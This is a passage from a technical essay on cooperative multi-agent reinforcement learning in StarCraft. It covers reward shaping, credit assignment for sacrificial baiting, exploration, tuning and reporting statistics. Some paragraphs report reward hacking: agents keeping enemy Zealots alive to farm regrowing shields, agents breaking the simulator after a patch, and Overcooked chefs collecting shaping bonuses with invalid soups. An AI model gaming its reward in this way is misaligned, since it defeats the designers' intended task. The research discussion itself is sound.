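One scaled point therefore equals 64 raw points. The win bonus is worth 3.1 of the 20 points, and each dead Zergling is worth 0.7. A team that loses after killing half the Zerglings still earns 8.4 points, and one that loses with a single Zergling left earns 16.2. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z the win bonus is even smaller, at 2.4 points.

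Rewarding agents mostly for fighting works as long as fighting leads to winning. On 3s_vs_5z it does not always lead there, because the enemy Zealots' shields grow back. Five Zealots with 100 health and 50 shield points each make the raw maximum 1000. After scaling, the win bonus is worth 4 points and knocking down one regrown shield is worth 1, so knocking down four earns as much as winning. Zawalski and colleagues found that MA-Trace's agents had learned to win almost every battle there before they began keeping the Zealots alive for this reward. *AI Finds A Way* reports that after a patch closed the loophole, agents broke the simulator itself.

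### What a bait's death costs

By default, the bait's death does not directly reduce the team's reward. When Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in the original StarCraft, they used a reward that subtracts half of the damage the team takes and adds 200 plus the team's remaining health for a win. A death therefore lowers the return twice if the team wins. A Zealot in StarCraft II has 150 hit points including shields. If the reward counted shields as health and the bait would otherwise have finished the battle unhurt, its death would lower the return by 75 + 150 = 225 points, as much as the team gains by killing five Zerglings.

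In *UneVEn*, Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) point out that SMAC's designers, with QMIX in mind, deliberately left out any penalty for lost units. They add one back, using a weight p to set how much the team's own damage and deaths count relative to the enemy's. At p = 1, the two count equally.

The table covers three hypothetical battles on corridor. In the first, the team kills every Zergling from behind a wall of Zealots, and all six Zealots survive with half their hit points. In the second, one Zealot dies as bait and the other five survive with half their hit points. In the third, the team fights in the open, kills half the Zerglings and loses everyone.

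| Battle | SMAC default, scaled | COMA's reward | Own losses count equally (p = 1) | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, no deaths, win | 20 | 1505 | 830 | +1 |
| One bait dies, win | 20 | 1392.5 | 745 | +1 |
| Open fight, defeat | 8.4 | 90 | −420 | −1 |

Every reward in the table is higher for baiting than for losing, so none of them rules out baiting. COMA's reward and the equal weighting are also higher for the wall than for the bait. The default and the outcome-only reward are the same for both, except that discounting slightly favors finishing sooner. This may be why some LAN teams kept using a bait on 3s5z once they had found it, even though they could have won an open fight.

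Small design choices can discourage baiting in less obvious ways. *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (2018) penalizes lost hit points and subtracts another 10 points for each destroyed unit. It also subtracts 0.5 for any move towards an area with no units, so a bait running to an empty corner could be penalized at every step. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) splits the 200-point win bonus into equal parts and gives them only to surviving agents. On corridor, each Zealot's death would take about 0.5 from the group's 20 points.

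A charge for deaths also makes a good sacrifice harder to find. Suppose that the decoy game takes c points from the team for each agent that lures, since luring means dying. The sacrifice remains the best joint action as long as c is below 6. But against a partner who acts at random, Fight now averages 7 − c/2 and Lure averages 5 − 3c/2, so the initial bias towards fighting grows from 2 to 2 + c. Luring becomes the better reply only when the partner lures with a probability below

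$$\frac{6-c}{16}$$

This threshold is 3/8 without a charge and 3/16 with a charge of 3. The optimal roles are the same in both cases, but agents that keep exploring are less likely to settle into them.

Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues' StarCraft results fit this pattern. With p = 0.5, VDN and QMIX still solved nearly all the maps. With p = 1, they and several methods with less restrictive mixers failed on many, including 8m, a map with eight Marines on each side that SMAC classes as easy. The researchers attribute the failures to relative overgeneralisation. While teammates still act at random, attacking mostly leads to losses, so its average value falls below that of avoiding a fight. These runs measured success in battle rather than baiting, but they show that the same algorithms can succeed or fail depending on how heavily the designer penalises a death.

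### Paying only for the result

The default reward also shortens the delay between a lure and its payoff. In the stretched decoy game, the 10 points arrive 37 steps after the lurer's death, so only about 1 of them enters the lurer's advantage directly under MAPPO's usual settings. If the team instead earned the 10 points as damage, one per step from step 5 to step 14, about 6.8 of them would enter the advantage directly under the same credit method.

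The shaped reward also increases with partial success. If a badly timed lure lets the team kill twelve Zerglings instead of six, the return on corridor doubles from 4.2 to 8.4, although the team loses both battles. A reward that depends only on the result would be the same for both defeats, so the agents would get no signal that luring helps until a lure won a battle.

SMAC offers a sparse reward as an option, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In *Never Explore Repeatedly in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents received 100 for a win and nothing otherwise. On three maps, plain QMIX had trouble finding effective strategies under this reward. The paper's method, which adjusts exploration bonuses so that agents don't keep revisiting the same states, did better.

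Many results that researchers label "sparse" come from rewards that are only partly sparse. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) calls these rewards semi-sparse because agents still get a signal when a single unit dies, and it instead gives a reward only when all enemies are dead. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists its sparse reward as 200 for a win and 10 for each enemy killed, following the earlier method MASER. On the corridor map, the 24 kills would be worth 240, more than the victory. *LAGMA* (2024) also uses MASER's reward as its sparse version, and reports better results than QMIX and its other baselines under both the sparse and default rewards. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rewards agents only for defeating every enemy, but it uses three small maps that include neither of the baiting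 maps.

A team that learned to bait on corridor from wins and losses alone would be much better evidence of credit assignment than one trained on the default reward. Even then, any other incentives added by the training method would need checking. LAGMA, for example, adds an incentive to move towards promising states. In other methods, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places could reward a Zealot simply for running away from its team.

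### Shaping that preserves the solutions

Some shaping rewards come with a guarantee. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can add a reward of the following form without changing which policies are optimal for a single agent:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here Φ, the potential, is any function of the state, such as a measure of progress. The agent earns something when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses something when it falls back. Over an episode, the discounted sum of these rewards telescopes:

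$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of the final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does.

Suppose the potential in the stretched decoy game is 5 from the moment an agent has drawn the enemy away until the battle ends. Luring at step 3 then brings an immediate shaping reward of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Each of the next 36 steps brings a penalty of 0.05, and the last step brings a penalty of 5. Discounted to step 3, these penalties add up to exactly 4.95, so they cancel the early reward for luring.

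SMAC's default reward does not take back shaping rewards in this way, so a defeated team keeps the 8.4 points it earned for killing half the Zerglings. If the damage reward came instead from a potential equal to minus the enemy's remaining hit points, the team would lose reward when a shield regenerated and gain the same amount by knocking it down again (ignoring the discount), so it would gain nothing from the shield exploit.

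The agent that receives a shaping reward must also receive the later negative reward that cancels it. Suppose the training code ends agent 1's data at its death and does not set the potential to zero there. Agent 1 then collects 4.95 for luring, which is never cancelled, whereas fighting alongside its partner is worth 2.8. It would learn to die as bait without any credit for the win, even if the lure never helped anyone. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets the potential to zero in terminal states, which would avoid this problem if the code also treated an agent's own death as terminal for that agent.

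Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the guarantee to several learners in 2011, proving that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the joint policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. They also found in experiments that shaping alters how agents explore, and so can change which joint policy they learn.

This second finding is important for the decoy game because the game has two mirror-image solutions. If luring takes several steps and only agent 1 has a potential that rises as it approaches the enemy, agent 1 earns early rewards for approaching and lures more often, so agent 2 learns to fight. Giving the potential to agent 2 instead reverses the roles. Both outcomes are equilibria of the original game and both earn 10, so the theorem holds either way, but the designer's choice of potential determines which agent dies.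 In the climbing game, whose equilibria are worth 11 and 7, that choice could also determine whether the team reaches the better one.

A potential shared by the whole team gives every agent the same signal, so it does not assign the roles. In StarCraft, the units' starting positions or chance during exploration would still have to determine which unit takes which role.

### When credit assignment is a kind of shaping

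Foerster and colleagues call the difference reward a shaped reward and describe COMA's advantage as a shaped training signal. The first label is accurate because a difference reward is the team reward minus an extra term. In a one-step game, the agent cannot influence that term, so subtracting it leaves the equilibria unchanged, as potential-based shaping does.

Over several steps, a difference reward can change which behaviour is best, because an agent's earlier actions can affect how well the team would later do without it. Suppose two agents set off for a parcel, and the team gets 10 points if at least one arrives. Beforehand, agent 1 can lock agent 2's door, which loses the team 1 point. Agent 1's difference reward for reaching the parcel is 0 if the door stays open, because agent 2 would have got there anyway, and 10 if the door is locked. Locking the door therefore raises agent 1's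 total from 0 to 9 but lowers the team's from 10 to 9. COMA avoids this problem because its baseline does not change the average update.

Credit assignment and reward shaping can both add terms to the team reward, so whether one or the other produced a sacrifice is partly a question of terminology. It is more useful to ask whether the added term could have changed which joint policy is best. SMAC's damage reward can change it, as can a difference reward applied step by step, but COMA's baseline and correctly implemented potential-based shaping cannot.

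A recent method combines the two ideas openly. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HySTAR*, start from MAPPO's shared advantage and multiply it by a separate factor for each agent:

$$A^i = N\,w^i A, \qquad \sum_i w^i = 1$$

N is the number of agents, and the weights w come partly from learned estimates of each agent's value. If a successful lure has an advantage of +4 and the weights are 0.25 for the lurer and 0.75 for the fighter, the lurer receives +2 and the fighter +6. Because the weights are all positive, the method cannot reward one agent and punish the other for the same step. When the team's advantage is negative, the agent with the larger weight receives a larger penalty, whatever it did.

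HySTAR won 98.5% of battles on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, compared with 84.4% for MAPPO. MAT, an earlier transformer-based method, reached 97.2%, so the weights were not necessary for a high score on that map. HySTAR's agents, unlike MAPPO's, also exchange information while they play.

### Learned and generated rewards

An algorithm can also design each agent's reward. In 2019, Yali Du and colleagues introduced LIIR, which adds a learned individual reward to the shared one and trains each agent's policy on the sum. A second, outer update then changes the individual rewards to increase the shared reward that the resulting policies earn. In principle, LIIR could learn to reward an agent for luring, but the outer update optimizes only the team's results, so the learned rewards need not measure what each agent contributed.

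IRAT (Li Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from individual rewards that the designer supplies. Each agent learns one policy from its individual reward and another from the team reward, and constraints limit how far the two can differ. Agents learn basic skills quickly from the individual rewards, while the team reward is meant to determine their final behaviour. In the decoy game with agents rewarded for the damage they deal, though, the individual policy would learn to fight, and the team policy would have to overcome its influence to learn to lure the enemy.

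*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* compares shared and individual rewards using the same MAPPO algorithm on two foraging tasks. The shared reward led to cooperation on both. Individual rewards could speed up learning, especially with many agents, but the agents risked settling on a worse policy where they had to cooperate. To address this, the paper credits an agent with a teammate's reward only from the first step at which the agent's action could have affected that teammate.

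Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, show how much depends on which agent receives a shaping reward. They used a layout of Overcooked, a two-agent cooking game, in which the chef who can reach the ingredients has to pass them across a counter to the other. The team earns its 20 points only for a soup with three onions. The game's built-in shaping rewards the chef who performs each action, giving 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a useful dish and 5 for picking up a cooked soup.

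With only the 20-point reward, MAPPO learned nothing in this layout. With the built-in shaping, the chefs learned to collect the soup bonus without making proper soup. In 150 test games, all 407 soups they delivered were invalid, and 386 of them contained a single onion. Splitting the same shaping equally between the chefs raised the average return from 0.4 to 65.6.

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write and revise the reward as a program, using diagnostic measurements of which actions each version encouraged and how it divided credit. The resulting reward produced an average return of 87.2, against 37.3 when the same model worked without the diagnostics. The researchers then moved all the credit for placing ingredients from the supplier to the cook, leaving the team's total unchanged. The return fell to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1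 per game.

The supplier is like a bait, because its work leads to reward only through its partner's actions. But the result applies only when each agent learns from its own reward. QMIX and the usual form of MAPPO train on a single team reward, so moving credit between agents would not affect them. An unfair division of SMAC's damage reward therefore cannot explain why some methods learn to bait and others don't, although the total reward can still make baiting easier or harder for all of them.

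Wang, Zhao and colleagues ask multimodal models, which can read images, to compare agents instead of writing a reward. At each step the model receives images from two robots' cameras and decides which robot is contributing more to the team. A statistical model turns many comparisons into a score for each robot, and the scores serve as potentials for shaping. The method reached success rates of 52%, 68% and 46% on three cooperative tasks, and every baseline stayed below 50% on all three. Asking the same kind of model for scores directly worked less well.

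The best models agreed with the researchers' reference answers in more than 70% of comparisons. Those answers came from the benchmark's dense reward, so the test measures agreement with hand-written shaping, not with each robot's causal effect on the result. A judge that compares camera images could easily underrate a robot acting as bait far from the action. Robots that have left the field also take no part in the comparisons, so a robot that died as bait would get no score for what its teammates achieve afterwards. Because the method uses the scores as potentials, such mistakes should mostly affect how fast the team learns and which equilibrium it reaches.

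### Temporary rewards

A designer can also use an easier reward early in training and then withdraw it. Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues' method, UneVEn, learns several versions of a task at once, some with smaller penalties than the real task. At the start, 70% of action choices follow one of these variants, and the share falls to zero during training. The easier tasks teach agents to attack together, so they are more likely to discover that attacking together also earns reward in the real task. UneVEn did better than its baselines on every StarCraft map the researchers tested with p = 1.

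Moonshot AI used a temporary bonus to train the language model Kimi K2.5 (2026) to work as a team. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, learns to divide a task among sub-agents. Only the orchestrator learns, so there is no credit to divide between learners. Orchestrators tend to fall back on doing everything one step at a time, so Moonshot added a reward for running sub-agents in parallel and reduced its weight to zero during training. Moonshot reported that parallel work kept increasing as training went on, which suggests that the reward for completing tasks was enough to sustain the habit once the orchestrator had learned it.

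In the decoy game, a temporary bonus can lead the agents to coordinate if only one of them gets it. Suppose agent 1 gets 3 extra points for luring while agent 2 still acts at random. Luring is then worth 8 to agent 1 and fighting 7, so agent 1 lures and agent 2 learns to fight. When the bonus ends, agent 1 keeps luring because it would get 10 for luring and 4 for fighting. If both agents get the bonus, both lure and the team gets nothing from the game itself.

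## Exploration and tuning as a rival explanation

A reward can reinforce baiting only if some unit has tried it. A team may fail to learn baiting because no unit ever walked far enough from its teammates, even if the training method would have credited the bait correctly. Or its units may bait occasionally but fail to learn from it because the optimiser or network is poorly suited to the map. Both problems produce a win rate of 0%, as a failure of credit assignment would.

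### Ten steps in one direction

On the corridor map, a bait has to leave the group and keep going. A living unit in SMAC with no enemy in range has five actions available, four moves and "stop". Suppose that luring takes ten moves in the same direction. The probability that a unit acting at random makes such a run is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{10} \approx 1.0\times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in ten million.

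The usual epsilon-greedy schedule gives a unit little time to make such a run by chance. Samvelyan and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps and held it there. Avalos and colleagues used the same schedule for LAN in runs of 2 million steps, so the exploratory phase took up 2.5% of training. A unit acts at random for ten steps in a row with probability ε¹⁰, which is about one in a thousand at ε = 0.5. Over the whole 50,000 steps, each unit gets only about 4,800 fully random stretches of that length. The chance that any of the six Zealots makes the run in a given direction is then about 0.3%, or 3% with a schedule ten times as long.

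Real training is less hopeless than this, because an agent's greedy choices can be consistent even when they are uninformed. If an untrained network gives "move west" the highest value, then at ε = 0.5 the unit moves west with probability 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and it completes ten such moves in a row about 0.6% of the time, compared with 66% at ε = 0.05. Whether a unit wanders off may therefore depend on the seed, which determines the initial weights.

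A lure also doesn't need ten identical moves, and SMAC's reward for damage pays for partial success. But it only pays if the teammates left behind fight competently, and they don't while they are acting at random. More random actions make a lure more likely and less useful at the same time. (For QMIX, they also push the collected data towards the kind on which a monotonic mixer undervalues luring.)

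### Exploring with a plan

In committed exploration, agents pick a way of behaving and stick to it for many steps. In *MAVEN*, the learned policy draws the agents' shared random variable at the start of each battle, and its value stays fixed until the end. A separate network predicts the value from the agents' behaviour, and training rewards the agents when the value is easy to predict. This keeps the values from all leading to the same behaviour. If one of sixteen equally likely values made a Zealot run from the group, the team would try the run in about one battle in sixteen, but no value is guaranteed to produce the run.

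*MAVEN: Multi-Agent Variational Exploration* compares MAVEN with QMIX on a ten-step game in which a wrong joint action ends the episode. One path through the game is worth 10 in total and another is worth 13, but the agents only find out which is better at the end. Over 20 random initialisations, QMIX reached a median of 10 and MAVEN a median of 13. The paper also uses a StarCraft map where two Marines can reach an enemy Zealot through a short corridor or a long one, and the short one closes after 5 million steps. QMIX never recovered from the closure, while the MAVEN agents quickly switched to the long corridor.

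On SMAC's corridor and 6h_vs_8z maps, MAVEN did much better than QMIX, QTRAN, COMA and independent Q-learning. It uses QMIX's mixer, so better credit assignment probably doesn't explain the gain. But its shared latent variable also lets it represent payoffs that QMIX can't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. Avalos and colleagues left MAVEN out of their baselines because its exploration method could be added to LAN too. That is a fair reason in a paper about value functions, but it leaves open whether QMIX with better exploration would have matched LAN on corridor.

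More recent methods try to direct what the agents explore together. Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a game called Push-2-Box, in which two agents must push the same box to a wall and a lone push hardly moves it. Their method, FIM, borrows COMA's counterfactual comparison but applies it to changes in the state instead of to the reward. For each feature d of the state, such as a box's position, it computes

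$$\text{Inf}^d = \sum_i \Big\{ \big|\hat{s}'^{\,d}(s,\mathbf{u}) - s^d\big| \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{u_i\sim\rho}\big|\hat{s}'^{\,d}(s,(u_i,\mathbf{u}_{-i})) - s^d\big| \Big\}$$

where ŝ′ is a learned prediction of the next state and ρ is a policy that acts at random. The difference measures how much more the feature changes than it would if agent i had acted at random.

Suppose two agents each have five actions, and a box moves one unit only if both push. If one of them had acted at random instead, it would have pushed a fifth of the time, and the box would have moved 0.2 on average. Each agent's influence on a joint push is therefore 0.8, and the total is 1.6. When one agent pushes alone, the total is −0.2. FIM gives the agents a bonus based on this total, multiplied by a running sum of recent influence on the same feature. With a discount factor of 0.99, three joint pushes in a row yield 1.6,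 2.6 and 5.1. FIM then gives more weight to features that rarely change, so the box counts for more than an agent's own position.

FIM was the only method that solved Push-2-Box. QMIX failed, as did three exploration methods and two versions of FIM, each missing one component. Park and colleagues also tested FIM on SMAC maps including corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, rewarding only the result of the battle, and report consistent gains over their baselines. The damage reward therefore can't explain any sacrifice in these tests, but FIM's bonus might. A Zealot that draws Zerglings into an empty part of the map changes features that rarely change, so the bonus could reward luring directly.

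*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) uses no explicit method for dividing credit. The agents share one network, and each independently learns which actions tend to lead towards a goal state. The experiments, which include a reimplementation of SMAC, used sparse rewards and no hyperparameter tuning. So a team's success under a sparse reward may depend more on how it explores than on how it divides the reward.

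### QMIX before and after tuning

Hu and colleagues, who argued for keeping QMIX's monotonicity constraint, also ran the most informative experiment on tuning. They kept the mixer and tuned the other training settings separately for each map. The table gives the best median win rate (%) over five runs for the maps where the two versions differed by more than two points.

| Map | QMIX before tuning | QMIX after tuning |
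|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 93 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 93 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 84 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 84 | 90 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 96 | 100 |

The three largest gains include both baiting maps. Hu and colleagues also studied the settings one at a time.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Adam instead of RMSProp as the optimiser | Win rate on corridor up by 100 points |
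| ε falls over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 | Up by 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z; at 1 million steps, learning collapses |
| 256 units per network layer instead of 64 | Up by 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
| Multi-step returns | Faster learning with a small λ; harmful at λ = 0.9 |
| Replay buffer of 5,000 episodes instead of 20,000 | More stable learning |
| Fewer battles in parallel, for the same total data | Better results, but slower and less stable training |

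They added the changes incrementally, so the gains can't simply be summed.

An optimiser is the rule that turns an error into changes to the network's weights. RMSProp scales each weight's change by the recent size of its gradients, and Adam also averages the gradients themselves over recent updates. Neither uses any information about agents or credit. Yet on corridor, where LAN's Zealot dies as bait, switching from RMSProp to Adam was enough to take QMIX from winning no battles to winning nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues attribute this to Adam learning fast enough to use the large amount of fresh data from eight parallel battles.

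"The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge" suggested that exploration was the bottleneck on the hardest maps. The results support this on 6h_vs_8z, where a longer ε schedule gave the biggest reported gain, and partly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On corridor, the optimiser mattered so much that exploration alone can't explain the original failure.

Multi-step returns are the one change that does affect credit, though only over time. Ordinary Q-learning looks one step ahead. Peng's Q(λ), the version that Hu and colleagues used, averages over different look-aheads:

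$$G^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n\ge 1}\lambda^{n-1}G^{(n)}, \qquad G^{(n)} = r_t + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{u} Q$$

With λ = 0.6, the average look-ahead is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 steps. In the stretched decoy game, the lurer dies 37 steps before the win. The reward for winning would need about 37 rounds of updates to propagate back to the lure with one-step targets, and about 15 with λ = 0.6. The longer look-ahead speeds up temporal credit assignment but doesn't help identify which agent deserves the credit.

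### The rivals under the same settings

Hu and colleagues then retrained the methods competing with QMIX. For each method, they searched for one set of hyperparameters on two maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and used it nearly everywhere (6h_vs_8z got a longer ε schedule). RIIT is their own actor-critic method, with QMIX's mixer as its critic. The last column averages results over nine hard or super-hard SMAC maps and a predator-prey task.

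| Method | corridor | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 6h_vs_8z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 100 | 75 | 84 | 94.9 |
| QPLEX | 96 | 68 | 78 | 92.5 |
| VDN | 98 | 43 | 87 | 91.2 |
| Weighted QMIX (optimistic) | 96 | 56 | 75 | 90.5 |
| RIIT | 100 | 75 | 19 | 84.0 |
| LICA | 0 | 0 | 4 | 29.2 |

Surprisingly, VDN wins 98% of its battles on corridor with the new settings, even though it has the simplest mixer. The value-based methods now perform similarly on most maps, and with five runs each, a gap of 2.4 points between QMIX and QPLEX is weak evidence that either is better.

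LICA's result needs more caution. Hu and colleagues shrank its critic from 29.7 million parameters to 389,000 so that all the networks were similar in size, and they trained it on 10 million samples, whereas its designers had used 64 million. A method can fail such a test because the shared settings don't suit it. Hu and colleagues also found that earlier published comparisons contradicted each other, with QPLEX beating QMIX in one paper and losing to it in another.

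### What this means for the claims about baiting

Avalos and colleagues concluded that factored methods struggle to learn baiting, after QPLEX and QMIX won almost no battles on corridor. When retrained, QPLEX won 96% and QMIX won 100% while dividing the team's value in the same ways as before, so their failures in LAN's comparison were not due to an inherent limit of factorisation.

For that comparison, Avalos and colleagues list the settings they kept the same for LAN and its rivals, including the agents' network architecture, the game version, the ε schedule, the batch size and the replay buffer, but they don't list the optimiser. LAN used Adam and updated its networks twice after every episode, while SMAC's standard code uses RMSProp and updates once. If the rivals ran with their default settings, only LAN used the optimiser that later made QMIX work on corridor.

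This may not explain much of LAN's lead. Adam helped QMIX when eight battles ran in parallel, but LAN learned from one battle at a time. And the version of LAN whose advantages had to average to zero failed on both baiting maps, presumably with the same optimiser. Still, the comparison can't separate the effect of LAN's shared value from that of its training setup.

Several differences count in LAN's favour.

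| | LAN | QMIX, general settings | QMIX, tuned per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | about 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | about 40 | 75 | 93 |
| Training steps | 2 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| StarCraft II version | 2.4.6 | 2.4.10 | 2.4.10 |
| Runs per map | at least 10 | 5 | 5 |

LAN used a fifth as much data as QMIX and the same settings on every map, so it may still learn these maps more efficiently. Both groups of researchers warn that scores from the two versions of the game aren't comparable. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, tuning for that map alone accounted for 18 of QMIX's 93 points.

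A win on corridor also doesn't show that the team baited. Hu and colleagues report win rates, not tactics, and the MAA2C team in SMAClite won by forming a wall. The retraining therefore shows that factored methods can win the baiting maps, but it doesn't by itself show that they can learn to sacrifice a unit. The S2RL team, which has QMIX's mixer, is better evidence that they can. Even if tuned QMIX teams never baited, that would suggest poor credit assignment only on a map where a team can't do as well without a sacrifice.

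### Lucky seeds

Suppose that a method finds the baiting tactic in 30% of its training runs. When it does, it wins almost every battle, and otherwise it wins almost none. Researchers who report the median of five runs will show a success only if at least three of the five found the tactic:

$$10\,(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5\,(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.16$$

In the other 84% of cases, the table shows a win rate near zero, and a reader will conclude that the method can't learn the tactic.

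Suppose two groups test the same method under different names. The next table shows how often the method would appear to succeed under one name and fail under the other. With ten runs, this means that at least six runs succeed under one name and at most four under the other.

| Chance that a run finds the tactic | Median of five runs shows success | Identical methods appear to differ, five runs each | Identical methods appear to differ, ten runs each |
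|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 16% | 27% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| 70% | 84% | 27% | 8% |

A tactic that appears in between a third and two thirds of runs is close to the worst case for a five-run experiment. Using ten runs reduces the problem a lot but doesn't remove it.

LAN's success on corridor passes this test. Avalos and colleagues used at least ten seeds, and a method that found the tactic in 30% of its runs would succeed in six or more of ten 5% of the time. The rivals' near-zero medians are weaker evidence, since such a method would succeed in four or fewer of ten runs 85% of the time. The quartile bands in the learning curves help somewhat, because three successes out of ten are usually enough to raise the upper quartile.

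Reporting the best score biases results upward. Samvelyan and colleagues took their highest medians from a window of about 25 test points, each with 32 battles per run. Suppose all five runs have settled at a true win rate of exactly 50%. The win rate measured over 32 battles then has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the median of five runs has one of about 5. The highest of 25 such medians will average about 59%, even though no team improved.

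### How researchers recommend reporting results

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much such choices matter for single agents. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples of these runs to simulate separate papers. Median scores varied so much between samples that some published rankings were probably wrong. They estimated that reliable medians on this benchmark would take 50 to 100 runs. CURL had appeared better than an older algorithm, DER, because its developers had reported maximum scores. DER scored far higher than CURL when its scores were computed the same way.

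Since few researchers can do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend statistics better suited to small samples. They suggest computing confidence intervals by resampling the runs within each task, and using performance profiles to show what fraction of runs scored above each threshold. To summarise many tasks, they prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest.

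The interquartile mean is a poor choice for questions about baiting. With ten runs on each of 14 SMAC maps, it drops the lowest 35 of 140 runs. If a method fails completely on corridor, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z, the mean excludes all 30 failed runs. Per-map performance profiles would show these failures, and would also distinguish a method that wins half its battles in every run from one that wins all its battles in half its runs.

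Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, studied 75 multi-agent papers published between 2016 and 2022. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Papers also reported very different scores for QMIX on the same maps. On the MMM2 map, game version and training length explained part of the variation, but scores still differed between papers that matched on both.

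The choice of maps can also reverse a result. When Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed Samvelyan and colleagues' original data using a typical selection of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, QMIX's advantage over VDN vanished, and VDN appeared to learn faster. Averaging the 2019 medians gives QMIX 65% and VDN 53% over all 14 maps, but 58% and 59% over those six. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) reports that six earlier papers each used between 4 and 11 SMAC maps. It also uses the old map names for battles from SMACv2, so the same name can refer to different tasks.

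Gorsane and colleagues propose the following defaults for future papers:

- Ten independent training runs per task, with 2 million steps for methods that reuse old data and 20 million for those that don't.
- 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps, and a final test of 320 episodes with the best joint policy found in training.
- Mean returns and win rates with 95% confidence intervals for each task, and interquartile means across tasks.
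- A fixed set of maps chosen by the benchmark's designers, the same tuning budget for every method, and publication of all settings, code and raw results.

These defaults would have made the disagreement over LAN and QMIX much easier to resolve. The equal tuning budget matters most for claims about sacrifice, because ten runs of a badly tuned rival measure its performance more precisely but don't correct the tuning. A fixed limit of 2 million steps, however, favours methods that find the tactic quickly, which is not the same as assigning credit correctly.

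Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues found little change a year later in *How much can change in a year?* (2023), which covers 29 papers from the rest of 2022. QMIX's reported scores still varied widely, and the share of papers that gave a measure of spread had fallen from 33.8% to 31%. None of the 29 used COMA, the best-known explicit credit method, as a baseline.

Singh and colleagues also cite a finding by SMAC's developers that the original benchmark is so predictable that agents can solve it by memorising what to do at each time step. A Zealot could learn to walk west for the first ten steps of every battle without reacting to the Zerglings. This would make a bait's run easier to discover through exploration, because the same opening works every time, and on video it would look the same as a decision based on what the unit saw. SMACv2 varies the units and their starting positions to prevent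 this kind of memorisation.

Newer comparisons outside StarCraft suggest that the old rankings don't transfer well. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that many methods considered state of the art on SMAC and a football simulator may do worse than standard baselines on other cooperative tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls multi-agent evaluation "fragile" and says a method can look strong because of the map, the number of agents, reward shaping, implementation details or the seed.

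Even careful studies tune some algorithms more than others. *Coordination Matters* (2026) searched over the learning rate and the length of the ε schedule for independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. It chose the settings with the best average return across all seeds over the last fifth of the test points, which avoids rewarding a single lucky peak. But it ran MAPPO, independent PPO and MAA2C with a library's existing settings and did not tune them for each environment.

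## Tests that isolate credit assignment

Equal tuning makes win rates comparable, but it doesn't show why a team wins or why one of its units dies. The table ranks five kinds of evidence about a team that seems to bait, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Rival explanations it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | The team solves the map | Reward shaping, exploration, tuning and lucky seeds; the team may not even bait |
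| Chosen replays | A trained team baited at least once | All of the above, plus a memorised opening |
| Behaviour counted over all runs | How often a method leads to baiting | Reward shaping, exploration and tuning |
| Removal of the credit mechanism alone | The mechanism changes how often teams bait | The mechanism may help by widening exploration or easing optimisation, with wrong credits |
| Learned credit compared with true contributions | Whether the bait's credit is correct | The team might have learned to bait without correct credit |

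The last two kinds are strongest together, since each covers the other's gap.

### Battles that call for a stratagem

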